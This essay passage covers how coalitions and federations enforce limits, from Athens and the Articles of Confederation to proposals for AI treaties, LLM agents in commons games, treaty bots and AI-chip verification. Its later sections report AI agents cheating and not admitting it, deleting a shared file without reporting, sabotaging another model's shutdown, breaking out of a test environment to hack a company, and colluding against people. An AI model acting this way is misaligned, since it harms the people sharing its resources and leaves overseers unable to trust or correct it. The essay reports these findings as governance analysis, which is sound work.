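Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, tested the theory against eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years, mostly from outside modern Europe. They found no general tendency toward balance. Assyria came to dominate the ancient Middle East, Qin conquered all its rivals in China by 221 BC, and Rome took over the Mediterranean. Threatened states often left the fighting to others, misjudged who the main danger was, or failed to make the reforms they needed to compete. The difficulty of governing conquered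 territory, or the arrival of new powers from outside the region, often limited conquerors.

These cases make it hard to assume that a coalition will appear when one is needed. They don't give a reliable failure rate for balancing, though, because famous empires leave better records than rulers who were stopped early.

Defenders of balance-of-power theory usually reply that balancing has worked in Europe for five hundred years. The Habsburgs, Louis XIV, Napoleon, and Germany in both world wars all faced large coalitions, and none of them dominated the continent for long. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, object that the theory was built on European evidence, so Europe can't show that it applies elsewhere. The two coalitions against Germany also needed the United States, which fits the finding about new powers from outside. Duck of Minerva's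 *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009) sensibly concludes that the strong versions of the theory fail but a weaker one might survive.

The political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson found that European states often combined against the strongest land power but rarely against the strongest sea power, which threatened their territory less. A country that leads in AI might look more like a sea power to its partners, since it would sell them useful services without needing to mass troops on their borders. Members of a league may be especially slow to react as one state becomes their ruler, because they have been relying on that state for protection.

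### Warning signs in an AI coalition

If several countries agree to limit dangerous AI systems, and one of them supplies most of the computing power, monitoring or military force, the others could learn from the older leagues what to watch for.

| In earlier leagues | In an AI coalition |
|---|---|
| Allies paid for Athenian ships | Members rent the leader's computing power and stop building their own |
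| Athenians ran the League's finances | The leader's staff run inspections, and the others see only summaries |
| Rome kept Latin cities from dealing with one another | Members have agreements with the leader but few among themselves |
| Thasos fought Athens alone | The leader punishes one member while the rest stand aside |
| Payments continued after the war with Persia | Emergency powers outlast the emergency |
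| Athenian courts heard appeals from Chalkis | The leader judges alleged violations, including its own |

The first two signs deserve the most attention because they can appear while the other members still have time to act. Emergency powers and one-sided courts are easier to recognize as abuses, but by the time they appear, members may be unable to resist.

Members could test their position by asking whether they could detect and respond to a violation without the leader. If not, they could not hold the leader to the agreement either.

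Members might accept this anyway because the leader could monitor ordinary members better than they monitor each other. In the earlier example, nine members watching a tenth catch 61% of its violations. If they close their own programs and rely on a better system that the leader runs, they might catch 90% of violations by ordinary members. But they would catch none of the leader's violations, which are the most dangerous, assuming that it doesn't report itself.

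The time a member would need to replace what the leader supplies is a good measure of how hard it is to leave. If a country would need two years to build its own data centers, it can't credibly threaten to leave next month. When a city rebelled, Athens had to send a fleet and besiege it, which gave the other allies time to respond, though they didn't. A country that hosts its partners' AI systems could cut them off within minutes.

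Since the leading AI developers are American, a coalition of the United States and its allies would probably show the first sign as soon as it formed. The allies would therefore have to protect themselves from the start, by pooling enough computing power of their own to keep working if the United States cut them off and by running a separate monitoring team with access to American facilities. This would cost more than relying on the United States, just as crewing their own ships was more trouble for the Greek cities than sending Athens the money.

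## How federal and confederal constitutions divide the power to enforce

The Greek allies handed their ships to Athens, a fellow member of their league. States can instead give power to a central body that belongs to none of them. They then have to decide who holds armed force, who collects taxes, who judges disputes and whether a member may leave. The United States first tried a confederation and, within a decade, replaced it with a federation, whose central government can act directly on citizens as well as on the states.

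### Thirteen states and an unpaid bill

Under the Articles of Confederation, which took effect in 1781, Congress could declare war and borrow money, but it couldn't tax anyone. Instead, it calculated each state's share of common costs and sent the state a request for payment, called a requisition. The states were legally required to pay but faced no penalty if they didn't.

Congress had used the same system before the Articles, and the results got worse over time. The first two rows below come from *Towards Fiscalization of the European Union?* (Woźniakowski, 2016), and the third comes from the encyclopedia entry *The Confederation*. In the last row, the amount requested comes from Documenting the American South and the share paid comes from Financial History (2015).

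| Requisitions | Requested | Share paid |
|---|---|---|
| November 1777 to October 1779 | $95 million | 58% |
| August 1780 to March 1781 | $10.6 million | 15% |
| 1782 and 1783 | $10 million | 15% |
| August 1786 | $3.8 million | 2% |

The dollar amounts aren't comparable, because paper money lost most of its value during the war. War also made the states poor, but poverty can't explain the trend. Dougherty (2000) points out in *The History of State Compliance* that the states were more able to raise money once the war ended and less willing to hand it over. In 1786 indebted farmers in Massachusetts rose against heavy state taxes in Shays's Rebellion. Cain and Dougherty (1999) calculate in *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion* that the states had enough resources to fund a national army, but Massachusetts ended up using a privately financed one.

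In April 1787 James Madison listed the system's faults in *Vices of the Political System of the United States*. He thought every national measure would hurt some states more than others, and that local politicians would exaggerate the unfairness. He also saw that distrust could stop all the states from complying even if all were willing.

Suppose that one state always pays, a second pays if at least one other does, a third if at least two others do, and so on up to the thirteenth, which pays only if all the others do. At first, all thirteen pay. Then a bad harvest stops the first state from paying. The thirteenth stops because one state is missing, the twelfth stops because two are, and so on until nobody pays, even though every state but the first is as willing to pay as it was before.

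Congress tried to raise its own revenue through a 5% duty on imports, but any change to the Articles of Confederation needed the consent of every state. Rhode Island blocked the first plan, and New York blocked the second in 1786, although Congress had limited it to 25 years and to paying interest on the national debt.

### Why punishing a state means war

The obvious remedy was to let Congress force the states to pay. Madison supported this in 1781, when a committee he sat on proposed an amendment to authorize it. The Journal of the American Revolution's *Coercive Powers Amendment* (2015) discusses the amendment, which was not adopted. By the Constitutional Convention of 1787, where the idea was proposed again, he had changed his mind. Teaching American History's *Thursday, May 31* records his objection that an attack on a state would look more like war than punishment, and that the state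 would probably treat it as the end of the union. The delegates put the proposal aside without dissent.

Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist 15* that a law needs a penalty, which either a court or an army must impose. Courts can punish individuals because a sheriff can arrest them or seize their property, but no one can arrest a state. A union that makes rules only for states must therefore enforce them with soldiers, or its laws are just recommendations. Hamilton later called coercing states "one of the maddest projects that was ever devised," partly because several states would usually be in default at once.

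Penalties in most treaties target a whole country, so they also punish people who had no part in the violation and give them a reason to rally behind the government that committed it.

### Two governments for the same citizens

Under the US constitution of 1787, the federal government mostly stopped asking the states for anything. Federal officers collected taxes from individuals, and federal courts tried those who broke federal law. Import duties, which merchants paid at the ports, supplied over 90% of federal revenue until the Civil War, according to Woźniakowski.

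This also changed how a state could defect. Under the Articles, it could defeat a measure by doing nothing, but now it had to obstruct federal officers openly, as South Carolina threatened to do in 1832 when it declared two federal tariffs void. President Andrew Jackson prepared to collect the duties from ships in Charleston harbor, so that any violence would have to start with an attack on customs officers. Congress authorized him to use force and lowered the tariff, and South Carolina backed down.

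The division of armed force was less one-sided. The states couldn't make treaties, and they needed the consent of Congress to keep troops in peacetime. For this reason, *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences* (Mittal, Rakove and Weingast, 2010) describes the constitution as partly a mutual security pact. But the states kept their militias, part-time forces of ordinary citizens, and appointed the officers. Congress could have the militias called out to enforce federal law, and Washington used them this way in 1794 against a tax revolt in Pennsylvania.

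Madison argued in *The Federalist 46* that the federal government could not become tyrannical. He thought no country could support a standing army larger than 1% of its population, a limit of 25,000 to 30,000 men for the United States. That army would face nearly half a million armed citizens under state officers.

Some delegates found this caution absurd. When the convention debated a clause that would let Congress put down a rebellion inside a state without the state's request, Gouverneur Morris complained that they were creating a strong man to protect them and tying his hands behind him. According to *The Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787*, the delegates rejected the clause anyway.

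### Deudney's Philadelphian system

International relations scholars usually distinguish anarchy, in which states have no superior, from hierarchy, in which they do. Daniel Deudney, in *The Philadelphian system* (1995), argues that the United States between 1787 and 1861 was neither. The Union lacked the monopoly on legitimate force that a normal state has, and its member states had given up too much to be independent countries. Deudney calls this alternative "negarchy," an order based on the power to block. Its members face both war with one another and despotism from above, and a remedy for one can easily bring on the other.

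The same arrangement covered territory. Slave and free states had equal representation in the Senate for most of the period up to 1850, so either side could block the other. Deudney uses this balance to explain why, in the 1850s, Northerners who believed in a strong nation often opposed expanding it, while Southern defenders of states' rights wanted to annex more land.

The balance tipped after California joined as a free state in 1850. Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 with almost no Southern votes, and seven states seceded before he took office. The constitution didn't say whether a state could leave. Lincoln had an army of about 16,000, so in April 1861 he asked the states for 75,000 militiamen. Several Southern governors refused, and four more states joined the Confederacy. State militias resisted the federal government, as Madison had said they could, and they did it to protect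 slavery. At least 620,000 soldiers died in the war that followed.

Mittal and colleagues blame the war on two incompatible ideas of what the Union was, not on a constitutional failure as such. This seems too generous to the Constitution, since settling what the Union was is a large part of a constitution's purpose. But it is hard to think of a clause on secession that both sides would have signed in 1787.

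The system had still kept the peace between the states for 72 years, while their number rose from 13 to 34. Deudney considers it still relevant to the European Union and to the control of nuclear weapons.

### Four other ways to enforce

European unions split the same powers differently.

| Union | Who held most of the force | Who taxed citizens | Who judged disputes | Could a member leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
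| US under the Articles | States | States | Temporary panels | No, the union was "perpetual" |
| US, 1789–1861 | State militias | Both levels | Federal courts | The constitution didn't say |
| Swiss Confederation, 1815–1848 | Cantons | Mostly cantons | Arbitrators | No procedure |
| Dutch Republic | An army the provinces paid for | Mostly provinces | No common high court | No procedure |
| Holy Roman Empire | The larger princes | Mostly princes | Two imperial courts | No procedure |
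| European Union | Member states | Member states | Court of Justice | Yes, normally after two years' notice |

The Holy Roman Empire, a union of several hundred German territories, had courts that could condemn a prince but no police to carry out the sentence. Neighboring princes enforced judgments instead, in regional groups called circles. This arrangement settled many quarrels among small territories, but it also rewarded the enforcer. In 1607 the Duke of Bavaria carried out a judgment against the town of Donauwörth and kept the town to cover his costs. The arrangement also failed against the strongest princes. When the Empire sent an army to punish Prussia for invading Saxony, Frederick the Great routed that army and its French allies in 1757.

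The Dutch Republic set each of its seven provinces a fixed share of common costs, and Holland's was about 58%. Olson's logic predicts that a member with so large a stake will pay even when others don't. Holland often did, then tried to recover the money. Madison noted in *The Federalist 20* that troops had more than once collected the arrears. He thought this was possible only because Holland was stronger than the other six provinces combined. The Republic lasted about two centuries on this basis, until French armies overran it in 1795.

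In 1847 Switzerland successfully used force against its own member states, which Hamilton had called madness. Seven Catholic cantons had formed a separate armed league. A majority of the cantons voted to dissolve it and sent an army of nearly 100,000, which won in under four weeks with about a hundred deaths across both sides. The Swiss general, Guillaume-Henri Dufour, told his troops to spare civilians and prisoners, and the constitution the winners offered in 1848 left the cantons a great deal of power. This success depended on a large majority and a short war, so it is weak evidence that coercing a state is usually safe.

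The European Union has no army, and it relies on national courts and officials to apply its law to individuals. This works well for most trade rules but badly when the obligation falls on a government, as with the rule that budget deficits should stay below 3% of national income. France and Germany broke that limit, and in 2003 the other finance ministers declined to move them closer to a fine. In 2016 Spain and Portugal faced penalties, which the EU set at zero. The EU did not fine any government for an excessive deficit in the first quarter century of the rules.

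Woźniakowski traces the difference between the American and European unions to how each responded to a debt crisis among its members. The Americans gave their central government its own taxes, while the Europeans tightened supervision of national budgets. Henning and Kessler add in *Fiscal Federalism* that the US government neither requires states to balance their budgets nor bails them out. It therefore has no borrowing limits to enforce against them.

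The EU can also suspend the voting rights of a member that seriously violates its basic values, under Article 7 of its treaty. All the other members must first agree that a violation exists. The EU opened this procedure against Poland in 2017 and Hungary in 2018, and each government promised to veto action against the other. The Polish case ended in 2024, after voters replaced the government.

Withholding money was more effective. In December 2022 the member states froze €6.3 billion of EU funds for Hungary, a decision that required only a qualified majority. The EU has also deducted unpaid court fines from the money it owes Poland. Both measures resemble the escrow deposits proposed for climate treaties, because the center already holds money the offender wants. Withholding funds would have much less effect on Germany, which pays in far more than it receives.

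### A shared trigger for resistance

One objection to written limits on a central authority is that the courts, vetoes and constitutions meant to protect a promise may be no more stable than the promise itself (Levinson 2011). If a majority can ignore the promise, it can also ignore the court.

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, argues that limits on rulers' power last when rulers obey them out of self-interest, which they will do if they expect people to resist violations together. On this view, the constitution matters because everyone can use it to judge when to resist.

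Suppose the central government violates a right that states A and B both have. In this example, which uses invented numbers, each state gets 8 points a year while the right is respected and 2 if the central government gets away with the violation. A state that resists loses 3 points, and resistance succeeds only if both states resist.

| | B resists | B stands aside |
|---|---|---|
| **A resists** | 5, 5 | −1, 2 |
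| **A stands aside** | 2, −1 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to resist, A does better by resisting too, which would not be true in a prisoner's dilemma. If A expects B to stand aside, A should also stand aside. Either outcome is stable, so the result depends on what each expects. With these payoffs, A should resist if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to resist. A vague principle like "good government" won't produce that confidence, because A and B may disagree about whether the center has violated it. A breach of a rule such as "no troops in a state without its consent" gives both the same signal at the same time.

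Dragu and Polborn (2021) apply similar reasoning to officials. An administrator is more likely to refuse an illegal order if he expects his colleagues to refuse, and a widely known law helps each of them predict what the others will do.

A clever center can take from A alone and give B 2 points of the proceeds. B then has 10 points if it stands aside and 5 if it helps A. B will help only if it expects to be the next victim rather than the center's permanent favorite. If abandoning A means that both states lose their rights in every later year, helping is worthwhile when B's discount factor is at least 0.45. Athens divided its allies in the same way when it led the stronger ones against the weaker.

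*Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast, 2015) therefore argues that a constitution must also lower the stakes of politics, so that losing a vote doesn't threaten anything people would fight over. *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* (Mittal and Weingast, 2013) concludes that American democracy met this requirement by about 1800, except on slavery.

That is a very large exception. Southern leaders saw the constitution as a promise that slavery was safe, while many Northerners saw secession as the violation. Each side was clear about what conduct it would resist, but the other side considered that conduct lawful. The theory explains this fairly well in hindsight, but it would be more useful if we could use it to predict which disagreements a constitution can survive.

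### Why federations centralize or break up

The political scientist William Riker argued in *Federalism* (1964) that politicians form federations because of a military threat or opportunity. Woźniakowski thinks an internal threat can have a similar effect, and attributes the US federal taxing power to the fear that tax revolts like Shays's Rebellion would spread. If either is right, the bargain should weaken once the danger has passed, as alliances do.

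Riker thought a federation's central government tended to lose influence to the members if it could decide only a few things without their approval, and to gain influence at their expense if it could decide many. In his account, political parties do more than legal clauses to slow either shift, because national leaders who need local politicians' help to win elections have to leave them some power. When one disciplined party runs every level of government, as in the Soviet Union, a federal constitution does not restrain anyone.

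Jenna Bednar's *The Robust Federation* (2009) describes three ways to break the federal bargain: the center can encroach on the members, members can shirk their duties, and members can shift costs onto one another. Madison's list of 1787 has many examples of the last two. The book's main claim is that no single safeguard can handle all three. Courts can correct small violations but can't stop an army, while the threat of secession or revolt can deter a major abuse but isn't credible in a dispute over a road budget. Several imperfect safeguards can make up for one another's weaknesses if they respond to different kinds of violation, and if the mild ones take effect early enough that members rarely need the severe ones.

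Jonathan Lemco found in 1991 that 27 of 44 federations from about two centuries had broken apart or become unitary states. But systems that divide power between a central authority and its members can last a long time. The Holy Roman Empire lasted for three centuries after it set up its main court in 1495, and Switzerland has been a federation since 1848.

A union whose members keep most of the weapons seems unstable. The Americans and the Swiss both fought civil wars under such arrangements and then strengthened the center. Foreign armies brought down the Dutch Republic and the Holy Roman Empire, which had similar arrangements. The EU is an exception so far, though most of its members have had American protection through NATO. In Switzerland and the United States today, the center controls the main armed forces, and the members protect themselves through taxes, courts and elections. These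 protections do limit the center, but they depend on soldiers and officials refusing to help a ruler override them.

### What AI-armed states would need

A federation to control dangerous AI could borrow most easily from the US Constitution of 1787. Its central body would license data centers, charge fees to the companies that run them, and take individual executives and engineers to court, without waiting for member governments to act. A government that wanted to cheat would then have to hide facilities from the federation's inspectors or physically block the inspectors from entering. Blocking them would be a clear trigger for the other members to respond.

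Armed force is much harder to divide. The center should be able to overpower any single member but not a group of them. If five members have 20 units of military power each, a center with 30 can defeat any one of them, and any two can defeat it. If instead two members have 45 each and a third has 10, the center needs more than 45 to coerce either large member, and the other two members together might not be able to stop it. The only reliable check would be an alliance between the two main rivals. If one member had 60 and the rest had 40 between them, a center strong enough to restrain the largest could defeat all the others together.

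The real distribution is closer to the second case. A federation that included the United States and China would probably have to do without an army and use money, chips and access to shared systems as the EU uses its budget. It could therefore discipline small members much more easily than it could discipline the two that matter most.

Madison's calculation also no longer holds. He could assume that the center's army would never exceed 1% of the population, because other people had to grow the soldiers' food. Drones and AI systems have no such limit, so the balance of power between the center and its members could change within a few years. The members would need a limit on the center's own computing power, and their own inspectors to verify it.

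Human soldiers can refuse orders, which is another safeguard that automation could remove. Deudney notes that the Massachusetts militia refused to suppress Shays's Rebellion. An AI-run force would preserve this safeguard for a government's members only if its builders designed it to refuse unlawful orders and the members could verify that they did.

The founders would also have to write a clause on leaving the federation, which the US Constitution lacks. A right to leave with two years' notice, as in the EU, would be dangerous if a departing member could build a decisive weapon in that time. A ban on leaving would keep cautious governments from joining. A possible compromise is to let members leave while inspections continue for several years and the federation keeps their deposits, but a powerful member could still expel the inspectors when it leaves.

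## Can AI agents enforce limits on one another?

So far, the members of every arrangement have been people or governments. But AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, increasingly deal with one another, and a world with many powerful AIs would need them to respect limits. To test whether they can, researchers have started putting agents built on language models into shared-resource games like those Ostrom ran with human volunteers.

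### A fishery run by language models

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches in private, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tons. The group can therefore take 50 tons a month forever, or 10 each. If each agent takes 12, the lake starts the second month with 80 tons and the third with 40, which is less than the 60 tons they need to take 12 each again.

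The researchers ran this game and two others with the same arithmetic, using copies of one model at a time. Most models never kept a resource going for twelve months. The best, GPT-4o, did so in 53% of runs. Talking to one another reduced the agents' overuse by 21%.

In one test of those models, which are now old, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a fifth joined with instructions to care only about its own profit. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. In at least one run, the other agents talked the newcomer into catching less, but they had no way to penalize it.

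Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let agents write laws as short computer programs, test them and pass them by majority vote. When fish were plentiful, groups that could make laws got through all twelve rounds without anyone starving in 75% of runs, compared with 52.5% for groups that couldn't. The difference could be chance, since it isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. When the lake could no longer feed all five agents, law-making groups succeeded in only one run out of 40.

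The agents often saw that removing a member would save the group. Laws that removed a named member made up 17% of proposals, but only 1.6% of those laws passed. In a separate test, agents approved a removal law 8% of the time when a preview named the victim, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen only in a future crisis. The victims hadn't necessarily cheated, so this isn't quite a test of punishment. But a group unwilling to expel anyone lacks the penalty that Japanese villages kept as a last resort.

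Rehm also tried letting one agent pass laws alone. Survival under scarcity rose from 2.5% to 15%, which again could be chance. In this small experiment, starting the group with a stocked treasury helped more than giving it a ruler. The group survived in 11 of 40 runs (27.5%) and kept all five members in ten of those 11.

### Smarter agents and free riding

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven agents play 15 rounds of a game without talking. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the program multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. If all seven shared one pool, each token contributed returned only 0.23 tokens to the agent that put it in. Agents could also join a group with sanctions, where a member could spend one token to either take three tokens from another member or give that member one.

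Agents running Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average and never free rode. Those running o1-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, contributed 5.4 and free rode 69% of the time. The related o1-preview free rode 51% of the time. But o3-mini, another reasoning model, never did at its medium setting, so reasoning doesn't always lead to free riding.

The more cooperative models also enforced their norms differently from people. In the human experiment that inspired this one, players punished more often than they rewarded, while Llama and GPT-4o used rewards almost exclusively. Rewards suit a group of cooperators but do little to deter a determined free rider.

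A model may also cooperate for reasons unrelated to enforcement. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested the fairly small Qwen 2.5 models in groups of four. Human contributions in this game usually decline, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. The models didn't start defecting even in a round they had been told was the last, which the threat of retaliation can't explain because nobody could retaliate afterwards. A larger benchmark of 25 models, which Teo cites, did find defection in the final round.

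More recent models behave much like the selfish players of game theory. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximize their own points in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Without enforcement, every model except the old GPT-4o nearly always defected. The researchers then added different ways to support cooperation. In the table, 0% means everybody defects and 100% means everybody cooperates.

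| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain | After selection | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% | Nobody |
| Changing partners who can see each other's records | 23–32% | Not measured | Later partners |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% | The other player |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate to it | 70% | 100% | The experiment's software |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80% | Almost 100% | The experiment's software |

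The two best arrangements rely on software that no player can disobey, and states have no equivalent. In repeated play, the players enforce cooperation themselves, and this did reasonably well. Reputation did worst, although it is probably closest to how agents from different companies would meet online. The models even cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record.

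The "after selection" column shows what happened when better-scoring models gradually took over the population. Selection drove out the more cooperative models when there was no enforcement, but drove out the agents that cooperated badly when there was. This supports Beren Millidge's view that competition can favor cooperation, but only where something already makes cheating unprofitable.

### What a few cheats do to a mixed population

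The fishery experiments used copies of a single model, but real populations will contain many models that differ widely in reliability. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, a small commons problem, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

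Suppose ten agents share a resource and each cheats at its measured rate, independently of the others. If all ten are as reliable as Astra, there is an 8% chance that at least one cheats in a given round. Replace one of them with Gemini 3.8 Flash and the chance rises to 65%. (The tests didn't involve agreements between agents, so these figures are only illustrative.)

One member that takes too much can also force the rest to take less. If one agent in GovSim catches 30 tons of fish a month, the other four have to cut their catch from 10 tons each to 5 to keep the fish stock stable. Agents that cooperate only while others do would probably stop limiting their catch instead.

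A group could admit only models that do well on tests like Gray Swan's, though developers might then train their models to pass those tests. Asking agents whether they cheated won't be enough. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most didn't admit it when asked.

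### Agents that read each other's code

Programs have one advantage over people and governments, which is that they can show one another how they will decide. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analyzed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, you could submit this rule:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

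If your opponent submits the same rule, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3 points. If your opponent submits anything else, your program defects and your opponent gets at most 1 point. Neither of you can gain by switching to a different program. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. It works even if the players meet only once and care nothing about the future, because your program responds to cheating before your opponent can gain from it.

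This rule is fragile, since an extra space in one program's code would make both programs defect. Caspar Oesterheld later proposed a more robust version. His program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, say 5%. The rest of the time, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another, but each step has a 5% chance of ending the chain. After about 20 steps on average, one simulated program cooperates, and each program before it in the chain copies that move, so both players cooperate. A program that always defects against Oesterheld's gets 5 points in about one round out of 20 and 1 point otherwise, for an average of 1.2.

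The main practical difficulty is verifying that the code an agent shows is the code it will run. Two copies of the same AI model could compare their files but might still have different instructions from their users. Like the folk theorem, program equilibrium also allows lopsided or harmful bargains to be enforced as easily as good ones. Tewolde and colleagues list this kind of open-source play among the ideas they haven't yet tested on language models.

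### Almost perfect coordination, and two doubts about it

Some writers expect advanced AIs to coordinate far better than people can. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI risk, thinks sufficiently intelligent agents could probably behave as one agent even if people tried to play them against each other. As Assadi explains the argument, such systems could modify themselves to make their promises binding, then share their code to prove it. Anyone confident of this should think an evolutionary future very unlikely, since the AIs could agree to stop any race that nearly all of them disliked.

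Assadi isn't convinced. If these AIs resemble today's neural networks, their "code" is mostly a huge set of numbers that training produced, and they may understand it no better than we understand our own brains. An AI that doesn't understand its own code couldn't easily prove what it will do next year, because it wouldn't know. He concedes that AIs might redesign themselves to be more transparent, since this would help them bargain. But they might also get better at deception, and it seems too early to say which effect will be stronger.

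Rivals that can't read each other's minds could instead build a machine they both understand. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman have suggested "treaty bots", robots that the parties to an agreement design together to enforce it. Each party would need to trust only the bot, which it could inspect during construction.

But a party might sabotage the bot during construction. Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest, which a nuclear nonprofit helped run, about software for checking that countries had dismantled their warheads. Entrants had to write code that looked sound to expert reviewers but secretly approved fake warheads, and the winner succeeded. A stricter programming language, in which a computer can prove that code meets its specification, might have prevented the winning trick. Such a proof wouldn't help if the parties had misunderstood what the specification allowed.

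More builders would mean more reviewers, but also more potential saboteurs. If every builder tries to hide a fault, and each has a 5% chance of getting it past the others, then a bot with two builders has about a 10% chance of containing a hidden fault. With ten builders, the chance is about 40%. To keep it at 10%, the extra reviewers would have to reduce each saboteur's chance of success to about 1%.

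### Bargains against people

Agents that are good at keeping bargains with one another could also work together against the people they work for. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their methods could support collusion, where agents cooperate in ways that harm everyone else. For example, a contract that stops agents from overfishing could also stop them from undercutting each other's prices.

Even simple algorithms can enforce limits on one another. Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported in 2020 that simulated pricing programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one program cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while and then gradually raised them again. The same kind of temporary retaliation can sustain beneficial agreements, but here it kept prices higher for customers.

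Collusion would be more dangerous if it involved escaping human control. Rehm cites research in which models sabotaged an operator's attempt to shut down another model. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. These agents all belonged to one company, so the incident is weaker evidence about agents that work for rivals.

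AI agents could police one another, but this assumes they won't collude. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, object that each new layer of automated control also leaves less room for human decisions. They want people to lead the audits and to record the goals they give each agent. This seems right but insufficient, since they also say that manual checks can't keep up with machines. A more workable rule might require binding deals between agents to be in a form people can read, and large deals to become binding only after a delay. Agents could still reach tacit understandings like those of the pricing programs, which leave no contract to read.

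### Whether a treaty bot would be a ruler

A jointly built machine that only reports violations or releases deposits from escrow leaves enforcement distributed, because the members who built it still decide whether to use force. Assadi suggests that a global body would become a world government once it could directly enforce its decisions by force. By that standard, a treaty bot that could overpower all its makers would be a central ruler, even if they had designed it together and given it a narrow job. A bot that could defeat any one member but not several at once would be closer to the limited federal center described earlier.

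Much also depends on who can switch the bot off. If the United States and China built one and either could disable it, it would bind neither. If both had to agree, neither could escape its limits alone, but a country that benefited from a hidden fault could refuse to let the other fix it. A group of five members could instead require four votes to disable the bot. No single member could then escape the limits or block a repair, although four could still turn the bot off and act together against the fifth.

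A bot with real force would also need upgrades, since it could not restrain a member whose own AI had become more powerful than it. Each upgrade would give the builders another chance to hide a fault. If the bot designed its own upgrades, the builders would have to trust a system that was becoming stronger than any of them and harder to understand.

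## Whether AI-enabled monitoring favors many enforcers or one

Governments or a jointly built machine can punish a violation only after someone finds it. If dozens of countries can check the evidence themselves, they can hold even the strongest member to an agreement, but if only one country or agency can check it, the others have to trust its reports on everyone's compliance, including its own.

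### What monitors could check

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements focus on computing power, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips running for months. Chips are also easier to track than algorithms, which take up almost no space, or electricity, which has many other uses.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, divides the problem into four questions. These are whether developers used their chips as they reported, whether that use followed the rules, whether known data centers ran any large unreported jobs, and whether there are hidden data centers. A violator will look for the violation that monitors are least likely to detect. If monitors would catch a false report 95% of the time but a hidden data center only 20% of the time, a careful violator faces roughly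 a 20% risk of being caught.

The paper proposes six layers of monitoring: security features inside chips, devices that record data traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Each could eventually be used to answer all four questions. Inspections and satellite images would support these layers.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Main limit |
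|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | Where large data centers are | Available now | Can't show what the chips are computing |
| Chip registry with spot checks | Who has the chips, and where | Needs little new technology | Chips already sold are hard to trace |
| Reports signed by the chips | What code and data they ran | Needs major security work | Chips may not be secure enough |
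| Attached sensors and traffic recorders | Whether chips did unreported work | Needs research and manufacturing | Small violations may go unnoticed |
| Re-running parts of a logged training run | Whether the log is accurate | Partly developed | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| On-site inspection | Whether equipment matches the declaration | Available now | Takes a lot of staff |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any type of violation | Available now | Depends on what people will reveal |

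Inspectors checking a registry wouldn't need to see every chip. If 10,000 of a country's million chips were missing from their registered locations, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. If the country had ten million chips and the same number were missing, inspectors would need a sample of 3,000. In both cases, they would check only 0.03% of the chips. But a registry covers only the chips that somebody registered, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which reviews ways to track AI chips, leaves out consumer hardware. It also covers only whether the methods are technically feasible, not whether governments would accept them.

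Governments could try some of these methods before any treaty exists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests testing them through American export controls. It rates video inspections of data centers as relatively established and audits of rented cloud computing power as novel.

Chips that reported their own activity would give the clearest view. Secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software, which could then sign a record of each large job. But Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips, or the next generation, are secure enough for this. Hardware flaws usually can't be fixed after manufacturing, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The cost would be higher today, since Nvidia shipped nearly four million data center chips in 2023 alone.

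Sensors could be added to existing chips, but putting one on every chip would require millions of sensors. Using one per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, argued in 2024 that physical access can make up for some of the missing technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspection as deployable now, though it is labor-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. An agreement could therefore start sooner if governments grant more access, but they may refuse inspections that reveal too much about their strengths.

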